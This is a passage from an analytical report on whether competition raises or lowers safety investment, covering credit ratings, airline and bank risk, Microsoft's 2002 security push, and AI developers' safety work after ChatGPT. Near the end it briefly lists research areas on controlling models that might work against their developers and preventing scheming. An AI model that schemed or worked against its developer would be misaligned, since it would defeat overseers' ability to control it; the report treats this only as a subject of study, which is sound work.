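The car makers were competing to reduce air pollution because buyers who worry about it reward them for doing so. The garages were competing to conceal the same kind of harm because drivers with polluting cars reward them for overlooking it. This is good evidence that the effect of competition depends on what customers want, although the two industries also differ in other ways.

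### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors want it to be accurate, but the borrower pays for it and wants it to be high. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for a long time. Then another agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

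Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared these industries to see how the two older agencies responded. When Fitch's market share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, the older agencies' ratings of companies were an average of 0.19 steps higher, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. In a stricter test that followed the same companies over time, the increase was equivalent to about one company in nine moving up a step, and the result was only weakly significant.

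Ratings also became less informative. In one version of the estimates, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was low. They were only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Companies' accounts predicted default equally well in both cases, so the drop wasn't simply because defaults were harder to predict where Fitch had a high share.

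Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that an agency's reputation for accuracy, like research, costs money now and brings in profit later. If competition reduces the later profit, the reputation is worth less, and the agency has more reason to please the borrower who is paying today. This closely resembles the Schumpeterian effect. The problem is especially strong for ratings because a bond may not fall due for ten or twenty years, so investors are slow to learn that a rating was too generous.

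The evidence is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for differences that stayed the same over time, so any they missed would have to be of another kind, such as changes within an industry that affected both Fitch's growth and companies' ratings.

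Ratings of governments also show a mixed pattern. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after another agency, DBRS, did. Because the response depended on which rival was growing, it is hard to attribute to competition in general.

Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation seems to work best at modest levels of competition, which resembles an inverted U. But their data start with two strong rating agencies, so the data can only show what happened as a third grew. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of insurance ratings in which going from one agency to two improved the ratings. Together, the two findings would fit a peak at two agencies, but they come from different markets, and Bae and colleagues dispute the decline after two.

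Becker and Milbourn also mention research that found competition improved stock analysts' work. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and can soon see whether the analysts' short-term forecasts were right. So competition may help when the people who need accurate information pay for it themselves and can check it quickly.

### When profit pays for safety

Passengers can't judge how well an airline maintains its planes. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with higher rates of accidents and other incidents, particularly among the smaller airlines.

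An airline that is losing money may postpone maintenance or hire less experienced staff, since the saving is immediate and an accident may never happen. But bad management could also cause both losses and accidents. Rose measured profits rather than competition, so the link she found between low profits and accidents suggests only how competition might reduce safety. Flying kept getting safer after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, so any harm from stronger competition was smaller than the gains from better technology and other improvements.

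In banking, profit can encourage caution because owners don't want to lose it. Michael Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that American banks had once been careful because limits on competition made a banking licence valuable, and a bank that failed lost its licence. When competition increased, licences became less valuable, while deposit insurance still covered depositors' losses if a gamble went wrong.

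Suppose a bank's future profits are worth $100 million to its owners. They can make a risky loan that has an even chance of earning an extra $60 million or ruining the bank. The expected gain is $30 million and the expected loss is $50 million, so they refuse. If competition cuts the value of the bank's future profits to $40 million, the expected loss falls to $20 million and the loan becomes worth making.

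Keeley found that large banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer.

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) pointed out that borrowers also choose how much risk to take. A bank with little competition charges high interest, and a borrower who owes more has to pursue riskier projects to make a profit. More competition lowers interest rates, so borrowers take fewer risks and banks become safer.

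David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, combined this effect with another. Because borrowers don't all default at the same time, interest from the others helps cover a bank's losses, and competition reduces that interest. The following made-up example shows how the two effects can produce a turning point. A bank lends out deposits on which it pays 2% interest, has no capital of its own and recovers nothing from borrowers who default.

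| Interest rate on loans | Average share of loans that default | Share of defaults the bank can survive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 7.3% | 0.3 points |
| 7% | 3% | 4.7% | 1.7 points |
| 4% | 2% | 1.9% | −0.1 points |

Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that as the number of banks increases, the risk of bank failure generally falls and then rises, so bank safety follows an inverted U. Competition lowers the interest rates banks charge on loans, which reduces defaults but also reduces the income that helps banks survive them. The drop in defaults matters more at first, but once there are few left to prevent, the lost interest matters more.

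A theoretical result about banks is the closest parallel to the inverted-U in any of these industries, but it arises for a different reason. As competition increases, safety improves at first because lower interest rates make the banks' borrowers more careful. Cheaper AI models wouldn't obviously make their users more careful, so there is little reason to expect the same curve for AI developers.

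### Comparisons with AI safety work

Research that makes a model more reliable or protects customers' data is most like security patching, because customers want these improvements and often notice when they are missing. Competition may encourage this research mainly by getting developers to fix faults faster after release, but their models could still have more faults when they first come out.

Deciding what a model should refuse to do is closer to emissions testing. A user who wants forbidden instructions can try another developer's model, just as a driver can try another garage. Some leniency is harmless, because users rightly complain when models refuse reasonable requests. But a developer that loses customers over refusals has a reason to loosen its restrictions even where they protect other people.

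As with credit ratings, customers may not learn for years whether research on rare and serious faults was any good. A company that audits AI developers would resemble a rating agency even more closely if the developers chose and paid it. If several auditors competed for the same few developers, each might hesitate to deliver an unfavorable report.

The market for clean cars suggests that customers will sometimes reward a company for reducing harm to strangers. That makes it the most hopeful comparison for AI research that protects outsiders, such as removing information about biological weapons from a model. But almost no customer can check whether that information is gone, while any car buyer can easily tell an electric car from a petrol one. Even customers who care would need a test or label they trusted before their concern could affect a developer's research.

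Without such customers, research that protects outsiders depends more on what a developer can afford and what it stands to lose, as in airlines and banking. OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money in 2026, so they relied partly on investors to pay for research. Their high valuations give their owners a lot to lose, as a valuable licence once did for bankers, and stronger competition could lower those valuations. But owners have reason to be careful only up to the amount they could lose themselves.

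## Why did Microsoft, a dominant firm, invest in security?

Microsoft dominated PC software in early 2002, yet it stopped work on Windows for about two months so that thousands of engineers could look for security flaws. Its case is a useful test of the idea that a company with no serious competitors might neglect safety because its customers can't leave.

### The worms of 2001

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 13 July 2001, Microsoft learned of a worm called Code Red, which infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Code Red got in through Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. A second worm, Nimda, appeared in September. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) lists several ways it spread, including email, shared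 network folders and flaws in IIS.

Within days, the research firm Gartner told companies hit by both worms to look immediately at alternatives to IIS, such as the open-source program Apache. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner: Consider Dumping IIS* (2001) reported that Gartner analyst John Pescatore said patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly" and that this made IIS more expensive to own. According to a longer extract on OS2World, Gartner would stay worried until Microsoft released a completely rewritten and publicly tested version.

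Microsoft reacted quickly. According to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001), its Windows Division reviewed its security programmes and held conference calls with important customers around the world in late September and early October.

Some of its engineers had started working on security earlier. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard recalls that he and a few colleagues formed a team in 2001 to help Windows developers make their features more secure. In October, the group building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for web services, showed him some security bugs it had found. The group then paused development to train its staff and look for more bugs. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard wrote with David LeBlanc.

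### The memo and the halt

On 15 January 2002, Gates emailed every employee that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He told them that if they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, they should fix the problem. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it was more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top.

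The Windows Division stopped writing new code in February. Gates later told customers that Microsoft had planned to stop for 30 days, but the halt lasted nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reports that more than 8,500 engineers were involved, which works out to about $12,000 each. Microsoft (2003) gave higher figures of more than 11,000 engineers and 10 weeks. Other product teams also stopped development for one to two months each, according to CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

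Microsoft trained its engineers to write secure code and then had them search the existing code for flaws. They found half of the bugs through threat modelling, in which a team works out what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They also turned off or restricted more than 20 services in the next server version of Windows, so that a customer who didn't need the IIS web server, for example, would no longer run it without knowing.

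Most of this was safety effort, because it made only Microsoft's products safer. But Microsoft also developed tools that scanned code for common mistakes and turned the emergency work into a standard method, the Security Development Lifecycle. Senior managers authorised it in about 2004. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the main steps:

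- A security adviser joins the product team at the planning stage.
- The team models threats while it designs the software.
- During programming, it scans and reviews the code, and feeds the program malformed data to see whether it fails.
- Once the software is complete and in public testing, the team does another round of code review and security testing.
- Before release, a separate security team decides whether the product is ready.

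Microsoft published the method and said it wanted to share its practices even with competitors. It had a commercial reason to share them, because an insecure program from another company could let attackers into a Windows computer even if Windows itself was secure. An AI developer that sells itself as the safest has less reason to share its safety practices.

The security work also delayed products. Howard told Network World that security problems had held up Windows Server 2003 for nine months. Silicon UK's *Nadella* (2015) reports that Microsoft also put aside work on the next desktop version, later called Windows Vista. Meanwhile, Microsoft improved the existing desktop version, Windows XP, with Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004. Lipner and Howard write that security changes planned for the update blocked a significant number of the flaws that outside researchers had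 found in earlier versions.

The delays may have cost Microsoft far more than $100 million. *Craig Mundie Blames Microsoft's Product Delays On Cybercrime*, a Slashdot post by whoever57, quotes a 2012 interview with Craig Mundie, the executive who had helped Gates plan Trustworthy Computing. Mundie said Microsoft had been ahead of Apple in music players and touch devices, but lost its lead partly because it had to shift so much of its Windows effort to security. He was explaining his own company's failures, so he had a reason to blame cybercrime.

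### Did security improve?

Microsoft measured its progress in security bulletins, the notices it issues when it patches flaws. Microsoft published these comparisons in 2004.

| Product | Period compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on sale | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 (database software) | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
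| Exchange 2000 (email software) | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures count only bulletins rated "critical" or "important". The redesigned IIS had one bulletin in its first two years, and it concerned a component that was off by default.

These drops are large and appear in three different products, so the programme probably removed many flaws. But Microsoft was judging its own work, and a bulletin can cover several flaws. A new product also has fewer users at first, which gives attackers and researchers less reason to study it. The advantage shrank with time. Steve Lipner, who ran much of the programme, later gave eWeek totals of 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a drop of 61% rather than the earlier 78%.

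Microsoft's annual bulletin totals, however, fell sharply before Gates's memo and rose in the year of the halt. The company issued 100 bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Part of the rise could be a sign of progress, since people who look harder for flaws find more of them.

Fewer flaws in new products also did little for customers still using old products. A few days after Windows Server 2003 went on sale, MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the more secure server versions would take several years to reach even half of the computers in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* (2014) recounts that in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes, although a patch had been available for months. Another major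 worm, Blaster, followed that summer.

### Could Microsoft simply afford it?

High profits made the programme easier to pay for. On the day Gates disclosed the cost, Microsoft reported a 10% rise in quarterly sales and higher earnings. Its dominance also made the delays less risky, because few PC users were likely to switch to another operating system while they waited for the next version of Windows.

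But Microsoft had been dominant and very profitable for years before 2002, so profit doesn't explain why it acted then. When asked in October 2002 why trustworthy computing had taken 25 years, Mundie replied, "Because customers wouldn't pay for it until recently." He admitted that this was flippant. According to InfoSec News, his more serious explanation was that companies' technology chiefs had only recently begun to demand security, and that Microsoft had been selling to banks and other customers that needed it for only about ten years.

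### Did rivals force it?

Microsoft dominated PCs but not web servers, where customers could switch to Apache and some were considering it. The timing fits this explanation. Gartner published its advice in late September, Microsoft was phoning important customers within about a week, and the memo followed less than four months later. Gartner had asked for a completely rewritten IIS, and in 2003 a Microsoft manager said the company had "completely redesigned it". Microsoft might have rebuilt IIS anyway, but customers' complaints gave it a strong reason to.

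Gates's memo suggests a broader commercial worry. The full text, in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), mentions Linux, the open-source operating system, only as another platform with security problems, and doesn't mention Apache. His main concern was .NET. He wrote that people wouldn't be willing or able to use Microsoft's other work unless .NET was trustworthy, and that some companies were slow to do business online because existing systems weren't good enough.

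Microsoft could therefore lose sales even if no rival won them. Intel was in a similar position when it had to persuade people to replace chips they already owned. Arrow argued that a monopolist gains little from innovation because it already has its profit. That argument is weaker when the company needs customers' trust to enter a new market.

Rivalry doesn't fully explain why Microsoft invested in security. Howard's team was already working on Windows security in 2001, and the memo applied to every Microsoft product, including those with few competitors.

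### Did governments force it?

John Gilligan of the US Air Force made the clearest threat from a government buyer. In October 2001, he said agencies should demand more secure software and be willing to pay more for it, according to Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (2001). He became the Air Force's chief information officer the next month, with a technology budget of $6 billion a year. Acohido (2002) reported in March that Gilligan had met senior Microsoft executives and warned that the company could lose the Air Force as a customer.

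Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010) reports that Gilligan found the Air Force was spending more on fixing flaws in Microsoft's software and cleaning up after attacks that used them than on the software itself. But his threat to leave Microsoft may not have been very credible. The Air Force considered open-source software, and the cost of switching counted against it, according to TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on the United States Air Force Computing Plans* (2004).

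His public warning can't have prompted the memo, which came two months earlier, although he may have met the executives before then. The warning could still have helped to keep the programme going. Schneier writes in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force* that Microsoft later agreed to supply the Air Force with a more secure configuration of Windows, and that its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, was personally involved.

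Public pressure is harder to separate from commercial pressure. Gates cited the September 2001 terrorist attacks and the need to protect critical infrastructure, but he also wrote that flaws in a single product could damage customers' view of the whole company. Lipner and Howard likewise name market forces, critical infrastructure and public trust as reasons for software companies to improve security.

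Microsoft probably invested in security because the worms had made the flaws in its software too expensive for customers to ignore, just when it needed their trust to sell web servers and .NET. Government demands added to that pressure, and monopoly profits helped Microsoft respond on such a large scale.

### Ship first, secure later

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had offered an explanation for the earlier neglect. He argued that poor security comes at least as much from bad incentives as from technical problems.

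Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Many programs also become more useful as more people use them, and switching to another is expensive. The company that gets ahead therefore tends to win most of the market and keep it. Security work delays a release, and buyers can't easily judge the result, so a company competing for such a market does better to release early and secure its product after it has won. Six years later, Anderson and Tyler Moore still called this "perfectly rational behaviour" in many markets, in a passage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007).

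Microsoft's history broadly fits Anderson's argument. It won the PC market with insecure software and made security its priority later. On this view, it was then fixing problems caused by shortcuts it had taken while competing for the market. But we can't predict from the argument how long a winner will wait before fixing them, and Microsoft waited until the worms forced it to act.

### The risk of a monoculture

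Dominance can make flaws more dangerous even if the dominant company is careful. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the world's dependence on Windows to a farming monoculture, in which one disease can destroy the whole crop.

Suppose 1,000 computers all run the same operating system, and a worm disables every one of them once in ten years. If they were split evenly among ten systems, each with the same risk, a worm would disable 100 computers about once a year. The average damage is the same, but a single worm can stop everything only in the first case. A company that owns all 1,000 computers would probably survive losing 100 of them for a day much more easily than losing them all.

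Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. They also warned, as Windley notes in *The Cost of Principle* (2003), that Microsoft could use security improvements to tie customers more closely to its products. If so, a dominant company has another motive to invest in security, one that benefits its customers less.

An industry association whose members included several of Microsoft's competitors released the paper. Daniel Geer lost his job at the security company @stake because of the paper. According to EDRi, @stake said he hadn't asked for its approval.

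One advantage of a single supplier is that it can fix a flaw for everyone with one patch. But the patch only protects customers who install it, and many hadn't when the Slammer worm spread.

### What happened to the programme

In 2014, Microsoft closed its Trustworthy Computing group during a round of 2,100 layoffs. It dismissed some of the group's staff and moved the rest to its cloud and legal divisions, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014). Scott Charney, who led the group, said the reorganisation was his idea and would build security more deeply into the company. He denied that Microsoft had become less committed to security, as Fisher (2014) reports in *Charney on Trustworthy Computing*.

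In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and stole about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was "inadequate". It criticised the company for giving security investment too little priority, and found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

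Nine years passed between the closure and the attack, so there is no good reason to blame the closure for the attack. But the Board's findings show that a company can let security slip again after making it a priority. They also suggest that competition is not enough to prevent this, because Microsoft had strong rivals in cloud computing and still fell behind them on security.

Microsoft launched another programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. By April 2025, it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the initiative, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, or 15 to 22 times as much as the Windows halt of 2002, depending on which figures for the halt are right. But Microsoft kept developing its main products this time, so *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the company's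 claim that the initiative was the largest security project in history.

AI is a major theme of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The company writes that attackers now use frontier models to find flaws and combine them into attacks faster than people could, and that its own engineers use AI to find and repair flaws sooner.

### Would a dominant AI developer do the same?

Microsoft's programme is evidence against the claim that a dominant company will always neglect safety. A dominant AI developer that wanted to sell to hospitals or banks might have a similar reason to invest, since those customers could decide not to use AI for important work. But nobody can observe how much Microsoft would have invested with more or less competition, so this one case can't show whether it was on the rising or falling part of the inverted U.

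The leading AI developers also aren't in Microsoft's position. OpenAI and Anthropic were close rivals in 2026, and both were losing money. Anderson's argument suggests that companies in such a race will put off security work, and the winner might have to fix the resulting security problems later.

The biggest difference from AI safety is that much of the damage from Microsoft's flaws fell on its own paying customers, who could see it, add up the cost and threaten to leave, as Gilligan did. The flaws also harmed some outsiders, because infected computers attacked others, but most victims of the worst misuse of AI would not be the developer's customers.

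Microsoft also had time to learn from its failures. The Code Red and Nimda worms were costly, but the company survived them, patched the flaws and changed how it wrote software. An AI developer might not get that chance after a catastrophe.

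## Did safety work rise or fall after ChatGPT's launch?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had built comparable chatbots but hadn't opened them to the public, and its search engine suddenly had a popular rival. If competition affects safety work, we should see a difference in safety work between the years before and after the launch.

### What each theory predicts

Google was the threatened incumbent and OpenAI was the new leader, although their technology was roughly level. Meta and newer developers such as xAI were behind. The next table gives the predictions for how much safety work each company does and what share of its research that work makes up.

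| Company | Two-firm model, if customers notice safety | Race models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Level rises; share rises only if safety pays better than capability | Level and share fall |
| OpenAI | Little research while ahead, more once Google draws level | Level and share fall if its lead is short |
| Companies behind | Level falls; share could go either way | Level and share fall if they can still win by hurrying |

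If customers don't notice safety research, the two-firm model gives Google no new reason to do it.

Many outcomes would fit both theories. Race models usually hold a developer's resources fixed, but the launch attracted a great deal of investment, so a company's safety work could grow even as the share of its resources spent on safety fell. Google's results would be the most informative. If Google did less safety work after the launch, that would favour the race models, and if it spent a larger share of its resources on safety, that would favour the escape-competition argument.

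### Google and Microsoft hurry

Google had been cautious before the launch, showing its chatbot LaMDA in 2021 without releasing it widely. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's managers had told staff the company had to move more carefully than a small startup because it had more reputation to lose. American bankers were similarly careful when they had valuable licences to lose.

Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up its ethical reviews of new products and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March.

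Given the timing, rivalry is the most likely cause of Google's faster review. A faster review is a cut in safety effort, but it doesn't show whether Google's researchers did less safety research.

Microsoft shrank its ethics and society team mostly before ChatGPT's launch, so the case is not clear evidence that safety work fell afterward. The team, which helped product designers apply Microsoft's principles for AI, had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. A manager told the team at the time that senior executives wanted OpenAI's latest models in customers' hands very quickly. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had dismissed the remaining members.

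Most of the cut therefore came before the launch. Competition may still have caused it, since Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and could prepare for a race that other companies didn't expect. Microsoft also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing such work across the company, so the end of one team doesn't show that the total fell.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

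On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its job was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the date of the announcement.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. His sources were anonymous, and OpenAI hasn't published figures that would confirm or refute their account.

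Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety might have received far less than 20% of its computing power. Suppose the company had secured 100 units by July 2023 and promised the team 20 of them over four years. If it used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year after that, it would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the team's 20 would be 1.3% of them.

Safety's share of computing power also depends on what counts as research. Epoch AI finds that final training runs took only a small part of the computing budget for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. A safety team's share could therefore look much larger when measured against a model's final training run than against all the experiments that led to it.

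Despite strong rivalry, the leading developer pledged a large increase in safety research. But according to Leike and to Kahn's sources, the team then couldn't get the computing power it needed. This shortage is close to what race models assume.

### Less time to test each model

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its checks more efficient. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so part of the GPT-4 testing took place before ChatGPT's launch.

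More recent figures come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before releasing a model. Only two companies answered, and both chose "more than two weeks" instead of the next option, "more than three weeks". This is much shorter than six months, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of testing.

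A developer can spend less time testing each model and still do as much testing overall. One that tests eight models a year for three weeks each does as many weeks of testing as one that tests a single model for 24 weeks, but it is more likely to miss a fault that takes two months to find.

Outside testers have also gained deeper access. OpenAI told the institute that it gives some of them a version of the model without its usual filters or its training to refuse harmful requests. Its testers include the British and American governments' AI institutes and Apollo Research, none of which existed when ChatGPT came out. However, OpenAI said that many of its own employees were already using the model before outside tests finished, so those tests came too late to prevent harm from that use.

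Developers publish more about their general safety plans than they did in 2022. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

Companies have been less reliable about publishing safety reports on individual models. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the document describing its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.

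### More safety papers, but fewer from Google

The Future of Life Institute also counts developers' publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that monitored AI developers, compiled the list of publications up to July 2025, and the institute extended it.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
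| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The total nearly doubled in 2024 and hardly changed in 2025. If the pace of the first five months continues, 2026 will end with about 58 papers. The list doesn't go back before ChatGPT's launch. But research takes months, so some of the work behind the 2023 papers probably began before the launch, which makes that year a rough baseline.

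OpenAI published more safety papers in 2025 than in 2023, even though it disbanded its superalignment team in between. Google DeepMind, the main AI lab of the incumbent that ChatGPT threatened, published fewer. DeepMind's decline looks like the fall in safety work that race models predict.

However, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in August 2024 that their safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, or about 90% altogether. A team that nearly doubles while publishing less may be keeping more of its results private. Finke (2026) writes in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind were finding it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

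Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI still published six times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2023, although people who later left may have written some of them.

Some of those who left OpenAI continued their work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic the month he resigned, and Anthropic's output rose from 11 papers to 20 the next year. Safety staff who leave one developer can therefore strengthen another, with little change in the industry's total.

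Nobody has consistent staff numbers for all the developers. When the institute asked for them in its survey, OpenAI and Anthropic named their safety teams but didn't give their sizes, and only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). Wider estimates differ in whom they count. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* objected that the analysis included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI.

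Spending figures are even scarcer, and developers don't publish a total for safety research. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, less than 0.1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Most of its safety spending presumably goes to its own laboratories, which this figure doesn't cover.

### Safety's share of research

Safety's share of published research has risen quickly across the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a forum post, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019.

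| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two of the three conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

The jump came in 2024, which fits a response to the launch, because researchers had submitted some of the 2023 papers before ChatGPT existed. But most of the growth came from outside the safety organisations and funders that the post tracks. These groups were linked to five of the nine safety papers in 2019 and to 150 of the 954 that the post could check in 2026.

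A broader count shows no such change in share. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) reports in *Still a drop in the bucket* that safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. Safety research was still only about 2% of all AI research, the same share that Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported from ETO's previous edition.

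ETO counts anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, and its top ten companies for 2019 to 2024 include IBM and Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Its data therefore isn't much use for judging how frontier developers responded to ChatGPT's launch.

To track individual developers, Finke used a language model to classify titles from OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs and Google DeepMind's list of papers. Safety's share of the titles was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. However, a commenter on Finke's post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate website that the count missed, so the fall at Anthropic may not be real.

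A more serious problem is that developers keep most of their research on improving language models secret. If a company publishes ten safety papers and ten capability papers but withholds another 80 capability papers, safety appears to be half of its research when it is a tenth. Another commenter argued that public data therefore can't answer the question.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that 383 of 2,157 generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were on safety and reliability. That is 18%, compared with 13% at six American universities. The same secrecy affects this comparison, because universities publish most of their capability research and companies don't.

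Growth in developers' income suggests that safety's true share of their spending may have fallen. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to mid-2026, while it kept publishing safety papers at about the same rate. Paper counts don't measure spending, and much of the new revenue paid for serving customers. But safety spending would have had to increase enormously to keep pace with the rest of the company, and Anthropic's publication record doesn't suggest that it did.

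### Which kinds of safety research grew

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Two subjects made up more than 60% of them.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers from its internal workings) | 19 |
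| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design and unlearning | 10 |
| Model organisms (deliberately misaligned models for study) | 1 |
| Dangers from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of models that might be working against their developer | 0 |

Training with human feedback also makes models more useful, so its place at the top fits the escape-competition argument. Interpretability's second place fits less well, because customers gain little from most of it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability research could help companies meet future rules on explaining automated decisions, and that it is less risky to publish than research that attackers could use.

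They expected companies to have little future incentive to study model organisms, safety by design or interactions between AI systems. That now looks too pessimistic for model organisms. Anthropic funds outside researchers to study model organisms and control, and OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute that it has teams or projects on control and on preventing models from scheming. One likely reason is that models have become capable enough for these dangers to be worth studying.

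Automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to do safety research, has also grown. It was the main plan of OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023, and OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety teams and projects in 2026. Google DeepMind also has a team for it, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. This research may especially suit a competitive developer, because a system that can do safety research can probably help with capability research too.

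Research on other subjects declined. Strauss and colleagues found that companies increasingly focused their research on training and testing models before release, while work on bias became mainly a university subject. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as misinformation, persuasion or medical advice.

They blame commercial incentives, since companies have little reason to publish evidence that their own products harm people. Universities' continued interest in bias supports this, because it shows that there was still more to study. But universities can study bias cheaply from a model's answers, while few can afford to train large models, so the split between companies and universities may partly be a sensible division of labour.

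### The companies behind

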